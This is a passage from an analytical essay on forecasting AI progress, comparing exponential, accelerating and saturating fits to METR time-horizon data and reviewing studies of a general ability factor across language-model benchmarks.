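Evidence on messier work has since come from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and he finds the gap is widening. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released comparable detail. But if the pattern lasts, METR's trend could continue for years without being a good guide to when AI can do a researcher's job.

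METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data. METR's best estimate was that, on tasks that are easy to measure, Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's report (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI).

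This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' 2025 expectation that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time to a one-month horizon. But outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because, as 80,000 Hours notes, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much". Even so, the report is a reminder that a straight extension of the trend can be too low as well as too high.

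### Plateaus that forecasters predicted too early

Alexander's first example of people predicting the end of a trend too soon is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. In the chart he reproduces, each projection shows the decline slowing soon after the projection was made. Actual birth rates kept falling at about the same pace, so the next projection started lower and was wrong in the same way.

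Alexander's first case is the S-curve of Ge and colleagues, whose ceiling the next models exceeded. His second is solar power. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that annual installations would stop growing or even shrink a little, but they kept growing. Alexander attributes these projections to a "World Energy Organization", but the International Energy Agency publishes the *Outlook*.

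These cases show that a forecaster can expect the bend "about now" for years and be wrong every time. They do not show how often such forecasts are wrong in general, because Alexander chose them for their outcome, as his title for the list, "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", makes clear. One could also list exponentials that people extended too far, and the aircraft speed record in the same essay would be a good candidate. The solar case is also less clear than it looks, because the International Energy Agency presents its main scenarios as the consequences of particular policies, not as predictions, though many readers have used them that way.

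The UN and solar projections both predicted that a trend would bend at a date that nothing in the data supported. Alexander accepts that a known limit could justify predicting a ceiling. He says the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. For example, an epidemic's peak depends on how quickly the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it, and a good engineer could have worked out roughly where ramjets would reach their limit.

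### How long an unexplained trend should last

When nobody understands the process behind a trend, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He asks the reader to imagine a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would be an extraordinary coincidence if it was 100,000 years ago.

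The rule assumes that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is a years old and will last T years in total, the fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than a + s, which is the same as a/T being greater than a/(a + s). The chance of that is

P = 1 − a/(a + s)

Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The median remaining life is another seven years, since the chance reaches 50% when s equals a. The mean remaining life is infinite under this formula, because very long lives are not rare enough. The central 95% of outcomes runs from about two months to 273 years.

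The 22% depends heavily on the date from which one counts. The table repeats the sum for May 2026 with other starting points.

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, when computing power for AI training began to grow faster | 16 years | 11% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% |
| January 2024, METR's fastest period | 28 months | 46% |
| September 2024, first reasoning model | 20 months | 55% |

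The shorter ages are hard to dismiss because Alexander himself counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's doubling times and Epoch AI's tests both point to a change around 2024. His rule then gives a chance of about a half that the trend will change again within two years. That change could just as well be a further acceleration, so neither the 22% nor the 46% is the probability of a plateau.

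Forecasters also have some relevant information about AI. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power used to train the most impressive language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. They doubted there was room for many more such increases within five years, and expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the loss. They also thought training models to act over many steps might have given a one-time boost, but considered it more likely to speed up the trend. A forecast that uses this information deserves more weight than one based on the trend's age alone. Alexander would probably agree, since he offers the rule only to people who distrust models built on such information.

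### The wider record of technology forecasts

Testing one forecasting rule on many technologies and counting all the errors is fairer than listing famous mistakes. Farmer and Lafond did this in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), with historical data on 53 technologies. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and shocks in neighbouring years are correlated. They then made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened. The model predicted the size of the forecast errors well across many technologies and forecasting periods.

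In the simplest version, with unrelated shocks, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second, which grows faster, comes from not knowing the true drift. With seven past changes, the typical forecast error is 1.6 K two years ahead and 3.7 K seven years ahead. A forecaster should therefore extend the trend but steadily widen the range around it, and widen it more when the record is short.

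This supports extending the trend as a starting point, with some reservations. Long cost records tend to exist for technologies that did well enough for someone to keep tracking them. Costs can halve many times without reaching a floor, whereas an AI capability might have a ceiling. And a random walk with steady drift cannot represent a lasting change of pace, which both sceptics and believers in self-improving AI expect.

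In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets and found that a single S-curve did not describe them. Performance stayed level for long periods and then improved sharply. A forecaster who fits one logistic curve to such a record may therefore estimate a ceiling far below the level reached after the next jump. The pattern also counts against forecasts of smooth growth, because a flat stretch could last for years, and nobody could tell at the time whether improvement would resume.

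### Early scores that understate what follows

Early failure can also mislead, in the opposite direction to the first-step fallacy. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% the same day on a harness with features designed by OpenAI, but the 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier scores.

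A score can jump like this even when ability rises steadily. If ability rose at a steady pace from March to September and a logistic link function turned it into a score, the score would still have been only about 8% halfway through the period. Someone who saw that score in June and concluded that AI had barely started would have missed half the rise in ability. By late July the score would have been around 30%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, though three points cannot prove that ability rose steadily.

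Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest tier of mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors can explain only a little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty and no model could solve them, a score of 5% overall would mean about 9% on the sound ones.

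Both benchmarks started near zero partly by design. Kwa and colleagues point out that researchers often choose benchmark tasks because current models fail at them. A low score at launch therefore reflects how people built the test and is weak evidence of how far away success is. The two benchmarks are also striking cases, and benchmarks where scores stayed near zero for years would attract less notice.

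A published forecast gives a cleaner example because it was made in advance. *Think Fast*, a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT), extended a trend based on data from 2019 to April 2026. Its median prediction was that time horizons without CoT could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it predicted 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly saturated the tasks, but even the bottom of the estimate's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the level forecast for 2028.

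This result also counts against the estimate by Ge and colleagues that base capability began to slow in late 2024, because models' ability without written-out reasoning has kept growing, at least on these tasks. The test is indirect because the tasks are not METR's.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Ege Erdil, Epoch AI, 2025) explains that forecasts based on existing abilities are often too low because people tend to imagine a better version of the AI they already know. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne thought computers could do only what a programmer could set out in explicit rules. After machine learning succeeded at prediction, other economists described AI as a cheap source of predictions. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among AI's best-known uses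 by 2025.

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, Acemoglu starts with the 20% of work, by wages, that language models could affect, assumes that 23% of it is worth automating, and assumes that AI lowers the cost of those tasks by about 15%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but he objects to holding the 20% fixed for a decade because he expects new abilities to matter most.

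For tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that they are possible with a certain amount of computing power and data. AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that the total computation needed to find one lies between what developers have already used (10^26 to 10^30 operations) and an upper limit for what evolution could have used (10^45), with every power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16 to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil rounds this to 20% and halves it to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10%. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, for which he has little evidence.

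Erdil's criticism of extrapolation is more convincing than the method he proposes instead, and it does little to undermine METR's trend. He says extrapolation is often the more reliable way to forecast the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do to some extent. Software tasks have been in that category for years. Designing a useful evaluation may not be in it yet, and forecasters cannot predict when it will be by extending METR's software trend.

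## Whether the data can tell the curves apart

Sceptics and people who extend the trend mostly argue from the same data, METR's time horizons for a few dozen AI models. These data don't settle the dispute because no curve fits them clearly better than the others. This is partly due to how growth curves work and partly due to noise in METR's measurements.

### Why a ceiling is hard to estimate

A logistic curve has three unknowns (the ceiling, the early growth rate and the inflection date), so three perfect measurements determine it completely. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 100 might stand at 1 in year 0, 3.9 in year 2 and 13.9 in year 4. If the last measurement is 5% too high, the calculated ceiling is 258, and if it is 5% too low, the calculated ceiling is 60. If it is 9% too high, no ceiling fits, because the three points then rise faster than an exponential. METR's error bars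 are many times wider than these errors.

Independent errors average out with enough data. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (2021) that a harder problem would remain. The logistic curve is only one of many S-curves, or sigmoids, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which one applies. Armstrong thinks of growth as an exponential held back by a damping term. In symbols,

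dy/dt = r · y · (1 − g(y/K))

The function g is near 0 when y is tiny and reaches 1 at the ceiling K. On a logistic curve, g is the share of the ceiling reached.

Epidemics show where that assumption comes from. Once half the population has caught a disease, half the people a new patient meets can no longer catch it, so the growth rate is half what it was. This holds if everyone has the same number of friends, chosen at random, and meets them equally often. In reality, a person's friends tend to know each other, and people change their behaviour during an epidemic, so growth may start to slow earlier or later than the logistic curve implies.

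The table shows how far the growth rate has fallen under three simple choices of g.

| Share of the ceiling reached | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g is the square root of the share | 22% | 32% | 50% | 71% |
| g is the share (logistic) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| g is the square of the share | 0.3% | 1% | 6% | 25% |

A forecaster who measures a 6% slowdown without error and assumes a logistic curve will put the ceiling at sixteen times the current level. If the damping actually follows the square of the level, the ceiling is only four times the current level. If the damping follows the square root, a forecaster who measures a 22% slowdown and assumes a logistic curve will put the ceiling too low, at 4.5 times the current level instead of 20.

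Damping can also begin late, in which case early data show no sign of it. Armstrong gives the example of a new technology spreading first among enthusiasts. If the majority of buyers behave differently, forecasters can't tell from early sales when growth will slow.

Forecasters can sometimes get the ceiling from outside knowledge. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than the population contains. In the simplest model, if each patient infects R others at the start, the population reaches herd immunity once the disease has infected a share 1 − 1/R of it, which is half for R = 2 and two thirds for R = 3. Armstrong suggests drawing the pure exponential first and then estimating how far the real turning point will lag behind it.

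Time horizons have no equivalent of the population size. The known limits are on inputs such as money and computing power, and forecasters can infer more from these about the pace of growth than about its final level. The same difficulty applies to growth faster than an exponential. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a limiting term can start very small and still dominate in the end.

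### Four curves through METR's data

Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is the statistical test closest to the dispute. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line to the results. Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together with a Bayesian model, which starts from assumed ranges for the unknown quantities and narrows them using the data.

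It is an item response model with one ability per AI model. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but difficulty varies a lot among tasks of equal length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times longer. Ability follows a smooth curve over release dates, plus a random deviation for each AI model, because models released on the same day needn't be equally good.

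Moss tried four shapes for the smooth curve. Linear growth in ability makes the horizon grow exponentially, and quadratic growth makes it grow faster than exponentially. A power law can make it grow faster or slower than exponentially. The fourth shape is an S-curve, which puts a ceiling on ability.

All four curves fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, summed over the whole data set. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, were all about 0.067.

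| Shape | Mean date for a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Mean date for a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
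| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three rising shapes reach a one-month horizon within ten months of each other, and their intervals overlap. The forecast of whether horizons will ever reach a month depends on whether one includes the saturating shape. On choosing a shape, Moss writes "Your priors rule here", meaning that the forecaster's assumptions determine the answer. The true uncertainty is also larger than the table shows, because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

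Moss's linear shape has a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate for models since 2023. But it reaches a one-month time horizon in September 2028, more than a year later than the June 2027 date given by starting from Opus 4.6 and using METR's doubling time. Part of the difference is probably due to different definitions of "month". If Moss's month is 167 working hours, counting back from September 2028 puts the trend at 49 minutes in December 2025, far below METR's measurements. If it is a calendar month of 730 hours, the trend is at 3.6 hours, which is much more plausible. The difference may also arise because Moss's data end with GPT-5.2, before Opus 4.6 came out.

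A METR staff member, apparently Thomas Kwa, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that the other shapes would probably fit those years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly superlinear power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models, and the scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. The longer record has a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

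Tomas Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate, later fitted two straight lines joined at a bend. His fit put the bend in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times steeper than before. The bent line did only slightly better than a single straight line, and he described the result as leaning towards the bend.

Moss could say a little more about growth slower than an exponential. The power law allows for it, but the fit favoured faster growth. Recent acceleration doesn't rule out a later ceiling, because an S-curve in ability can speed up for years before it slows down, unlike a power law, which bends only one way.

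The title of Moss's post also claims that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. The claim depends on what "80%" refers to. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. If half the tasks of that length are harder and half are easier by the same amount, its chances might be 35% on the harder tasks and 97% on the easier ones. Its success rate on a random task of that length is then 66%. Moss thought METR had calculated the horizon for a task of average difficulty and that the horizon for a random task was much shorter.

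METR's staff answered that their method is closer to the random-task version, and Moss accepted that he had described it wrongly. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected Moss's figures were so low because Moss had treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

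For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 5 minutes by Moss's random-task definition, 110 minutes by Moss's average-task definition and 42 minutes by METR's method. If the curve is linear, switching between Moss's two definitions moves the date of a one-month horizon by only 20 months, between February 2029 and October 2030. The choice between a linear curve and one with a ceiling affects the forecast more than this large disagreement about the curve's height.

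### METR's sensitivity study

A month after Moss, METR examined how much its horizons depend on its methods. Its roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. To get error bars, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts and recalculates the horizon each time. The error bars are wide mainly because the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, only 14 tasks in the older suite took people between one and four hours, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a horizon.

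Running each AI model more times on the same tasks doesn't help much. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. An AI model usually either passes a task every time or fails it every time, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than attempts at eight different tasks.

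Opus 4.6 shows how far a single estimate can move. It was the best model at the time and the closest to the end of the suite.

| How METR calculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Result | Doublings below the standard figure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | 0 |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h | 0.4 |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 0.7 |
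| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 0.7 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1.2 |

In the second row, Opus 4.6's horizon gets shorter even though it is given better results than it achieved. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fit makes the whole curve shallower, so predicted success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. There are too few long tasks to correct this. The alternative curves that lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% do so for similar reasons.

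The third row covers task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high on average, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. METR added more noise to the lengths, measured the change in the horizon, and extrapolated back to a case without noise. It stressed how uncertain this extrapolation is and could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0 and 60%.

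About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a handful of machine-learning research tasks that take people about eight hours each. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0 and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. So the gain is probably real, but a few tasks of one kind account for a large part of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

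METR notes that most of these alternatives stay inside its existing error bars. Their larger effect on the newest models matters more for the shape of the curve, because an error that grows as models approach the end of the suite bends the line instead of only shifting it. Overestimating the newest models' horizons could hide the start of a slowdown or make steady growth look like acceleration.

### When a slowdown would become visible

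The horizon on a logistic curve is, at the inflection point, one doubling below the exponential that matches the curve's early growth. METR's usual 95% interval, a factor of two each way, corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. One can use these two numbers to estimate when a slowdown would be distinguishable from noise.

We assume that one new frontier model appears per early doubling time and that errors are independent. A forecaster fits a straight line to the log horizons of eight models, the last released three doubling times before the inflection. The forecaster then averages the log horizons of the three latest models and checks whether the average falls at least two standard errors below the line. All gaps in the table are in doublings.

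| Release of the latest model | Share of the ceiling reached | Average shortfall | Gap needed if the line is known exactly | Gap needed with the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the inflection point | 50% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| One doubling time later | 67% | 1.06 | 0.58 | 1.21 |
| Two doubling times later | 80% | 1.64 | 0.58 | 1.34 |

Someone who knew the exponential exactly could see the slowdown at the inflection point. A forecaster who has to estimate the exponential must wait about two doubling times longer, because small errors in the slope grow as the line extends. The eight earlier models already fall slightly below the exponential, which lowers the fitted line and reduces the last model's shortfall to about 1.4, still just enough to detect the slowdown. If the early doubling time is four months, the slowdown becomes visible about eight months after the inflection point,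 when AI has reached four fifths of the ceiling. If the doubling time is seven months, the slowdown becomes visible after about 14 months.

By this estimate, the inflection that Ge and colleagues dated to June 2025 should have become testable in early 2026, when Opus 4.6 exceeded their ceiling.

The real delay could be shorter, because errors partly cancel in comparisons between models. It could also be longer, because error bars are wider for recent models near the end of the suite, according to METR (2026). If the errors for the three latest models were twice as large, the forecaster would have to wait roughly one more doubling time, and by then AI would be at almost 90% of the ceiling. A change in the task suite during the slowdown would add to the doubt.

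Even if horizons abruptly stopped growing, forecasters could not tell at once. The next model would be one doubling below the trend line, which is within the range of ordinary error. The second would be two doublings below, and the two results together would be enough to show that growth had stopped. This is Armstrong's late-damping case, in which the forecaster has no warning of the stop and remains in doubt for about eight months after it.

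### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development have the opposite problem, because growth that is about to accelerate looks much like growth that will continue at the same pace.

On the three measures where Epoch AI found acceleration, the best fit among the eight curves it compared was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The comparison is no evidence against a plateau because none of the eight curves was an S-curve.

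A one-off change of pace and continuing acceleration can therefore both fit the same record. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well an ideal observer could distinguish steady exponential progress from accelerating progress. In its model, AI progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random moments, each multiplying capability by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays constant under steady exponential progress but shortens after each improvement if progress is accelerating. The observer sees every improvement and knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be if it exists.

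If each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next by a factor of e^ℓ, then for small ℓ the number of improvements the observer needs is about

n = (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

For a 5% chance of error either way, z is 1.645 and the first factor is about 3.19. The power of two thirds arises because the two cases diverge gradually. After k improvements, the logarithms of the two rates differ by kℓ, and the evidence from each wait grows with the square of that difference. The total evidence after n improvements therefore grows roughly as ℓ²n³, and the observer can decide once that total is large enough.

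Frequent small improvements reveal acceleration much sooner than rare large ones. With the paper's illustrative values, each doubling of capability speeds up progress by 31%. If each improvement raises capability by 5%, the formula implies that the observer needs about 45 of them to detect the acceleration. By then capability has grown ninefold, and about 42% of the expected time until the model's growth becomes infinite remains. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about eight, by which time capability has grown 256-fold and only about 12% of the time remains, though the formula is less accurate for such large steps.

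Real observers are worse off because they see model releases and benchmark results rather than every improvement, and they must estimate the starting rate. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that an unknown starting rate raises the number of observations needed by a factor of about 1.59. Their observer also knows that any acceleration began at the start of the record, while a forecaster may have to find the starting date as well. If the acceleration can be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations will reliably detect it. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations and do not forecast when AI will accelerate.

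### Which data would separate the curves soonest

Moss's linear and quadratic forecasts give a rough idea of when the passage of time alone might help tell the curves apart. When the quadratic forecast reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, the linear forecast is ten months, or 2.3 doublings, behind. If the two coincided in December 2025, they would be 1.3 doublings apart some time between January and May 2027, which is about the gap the fitted line needed in the slowdown calculation.

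By then, the linear shape would give a horizon of roughly 29 to 55 hours, at or beyond the longest tasks in METR's suite. METR therefore needs tasks of 30 to several hundred hours, timed with people who finish them. Without these, the shapes will diverge at horizons nobody can measure. Results since Moss's analysis lean towards faster growth. His linear trend gives a horizon of about 5 hours for February 2026, but Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. However, its horizon was about 7 hours on private tasks alone, and the best model at any given time should lie above a trend for all models.

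Longer tasks could also create a false bend. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the rate seen so far. If tasks of a week or more turn out to be unusually hard for AI, horizons will flatten even while ability grows steadily. To catch this, they recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time. Forecasters can also plot the ability estimates directly. On the current suite, these match METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling, so if the two later diverged, that would suggest the relationship between human time and difficulty had changed.

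Quadrupling the number of independent tasks of every length should roughly halve the standard error. In the slowdown calculation, this brings detection forward by about one doubling time, or four months at the recent pace. Adding that many tasks would be expensive for a four-month gain, but it would also make the newest model's horizon less dependent on a handful of results like those on RE-Bench.

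AI companies could tell the curves apart sooner than outsiders. They can test unfinished versions of a model on the same tasks every few weeks and see many small improvements between releases, which is when Li and colleagues' observer does best. Companies also know how much of each gain came from extra spending. If spending will slow the curve, as in the forecast based on reinforcement learning's share of computing budgets, companies could see the limit approaching in their spending figures before they see it in horizons.

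For the fastest curves, Ord identifies a quantity to watch that doesn't depend on the capability scale. He calls it the generation time, which is how long one round takes in the loop where AI systems help build better ones. Capability can grow towards infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. As long as each round takes several months, that curve is ruled out, however steep the capability trend looks.

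## The case that benchmarks measure one general ability

All the curves compared so far plot one number per AI model, which is reasonable only if a model's abilities rise together. The evidence that they do comes from tables of benchmark results. Researchers usually express how closely benchmark scores correlate as a share of variance, which is easy to misread without knowing how they calculate it.

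### How to extract a principal component

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each test. A researcher rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The total variance across k tests is then k.

Next, the researcher finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across AI models. This sum is the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would raise the variance without limit. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on until k components account for all the variance.

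The simplest case is two tests with a correlation of r, each scaled so that its scores have a variance of 1. The sum of the two scores divided by √2 has a variance of 1 + r, and their difference divided by √2 has a variance of 1 − r. If r is 0.8, the sum accounts for 1.8 of the total variance of 2, or 90%. The AI models then differ a lot in overall performance and only slightly in how much better they do on one test than the other.

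If k tests all correlate with each other at r, and r is positive, the best weights are equal, at 1/√k each. The variance of the sum consists of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of r, all divided by k, which comes to 1 + (k − 1)r. The first component's share of the total is therefore

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at r = 0.875, the first component accounts for 4.5 / 5, or 90%, of the variance. The other four components have a variance of 0.125 each and make up the remaining 10%. In real tables the correlations vary, and a computer finds the weights, which are larger for tests that correlate strongly with the others.

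The first component's share of the variance can never be zero, and even five unrelated tests would give 20%. The share equals r + (1 − r)/k, where r is the correlation between tests, k is the number of tests, and the second term comes from whatever is specific to each test. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of Spearman's work, leaves that term out, so five tests with a correlation of 0.875 would have a general factor with 87.5% of the variance. With ten or more tests and correlations this high, the two methods differ by only a few percentage points.

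### The correlations between benchmarks

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for freely available language models. He discarded the tests on which too many models were guessing, which left 22. The average correlation between these tests was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance, as it did on an older leaderboard with 88 models and ten tests. A model's general-factor score hardly depended on which tests he used. When Ilić repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests at random and calculated each model's score from both, the two scores correlated at 0.99 on average.

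This is less impressive than it sounds, because 19 of the 22 tests were subject sections of a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU. Also, many models on the leaderboard were modified copies of the same few originals. If a strong original and a weak one each have fifty copies, the strong one's copies will score higher on nearly every test, and the correlations will look stronger than they would among independently developed models.

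The published version, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* by Ilić and Gignac (2024), deals with part of this problem. They started with 3,862 models, removed 3,271 that were too similar to others, and gave the remaining 591 a battery of 12 tests. The average correlation between tests fell to 0.73, and the general factor's share of the variance fell to 66%. They had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one but found only one, which combined general knowledge with reading and writing. That narrower factor probably explains part of the drop in the general factor's share, because a single factor would account for about 73% of the variance at an average correlation of 0.73.

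Ilić and Gignac report that in human test batteries, the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. They suggest several reasons why the result is stronger in AI models, including that people's results contain more random error. A typical AI test in their study had 300 questions and a reliability of 0.97, on a scale where 1 means no random error. They put the reliability of the subtests in the Wechsler scales, a standard IQ battery, at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice.

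Random error lowers correlations. If two tests are equally reliable, the correlation without error is the observed correlation divided by the reliability. For AI models this gives 0.73 / 0.97, or 0.75, and for people it gives between 0.56 and 0.67. Random error therefore accounts for nearly half of the difference between AI models and people.

The AI tests were also more alike, since all were verbal and none tested spatial ability. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, or about 0.69 to 0.80 after the same correction, which is as high as the figure for AI models. With the reliability of 0.88 reported in the Wechsler manual, the corrected range is only 0.63 to 0.68. The general factor in AI models is strong, but it may be no stronger than the human one when only verbal tests are compared.

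Two other studies used different models and benchmarks. In one, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between about fifteen benchmarks from its own database. A rank correlation compares the order of the AI models on two tests and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and programming were largely separate abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

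Some pairs of benchmarks had only five AI models in common. Two unrelated tests would rank five models this similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.7, about 12% of the time. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, but a median over about a hundred pairs is much harder to explain by chance. The correlations may also reflect differences in release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything.

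*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. It used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, comparing each factor with those that random data of the same size would produce. Only one factor exceeded this baseline, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

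| Study | AI models | Tests | Typical correlation | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair of tests | About 15 | 0.73 | Not calculated |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | About 0.75 (inferred from the share) | 75% |
| Human test batteries | – | – | 0.45–0.50 | 40–50% |

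The typical correlations are almost the same in every study except the first, although the studies differ in how they selected models and tests. But all of the studies compare strong models with much weaker ones. Only ten of the models in Ilić and Gignac's analysis of model size had more than 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their study therefore provides little evidence about whether leading models, which are much closer in ability, differ mainly in one general ability.

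### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI designed the ECI to capture this general factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, sets out the method in full. It applies the item response formula to benchmarks in place of single tasks, with C for the capability of model m, D for the difficulty of benchmark b and α for the benchmark's slope, or discrimination:

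score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

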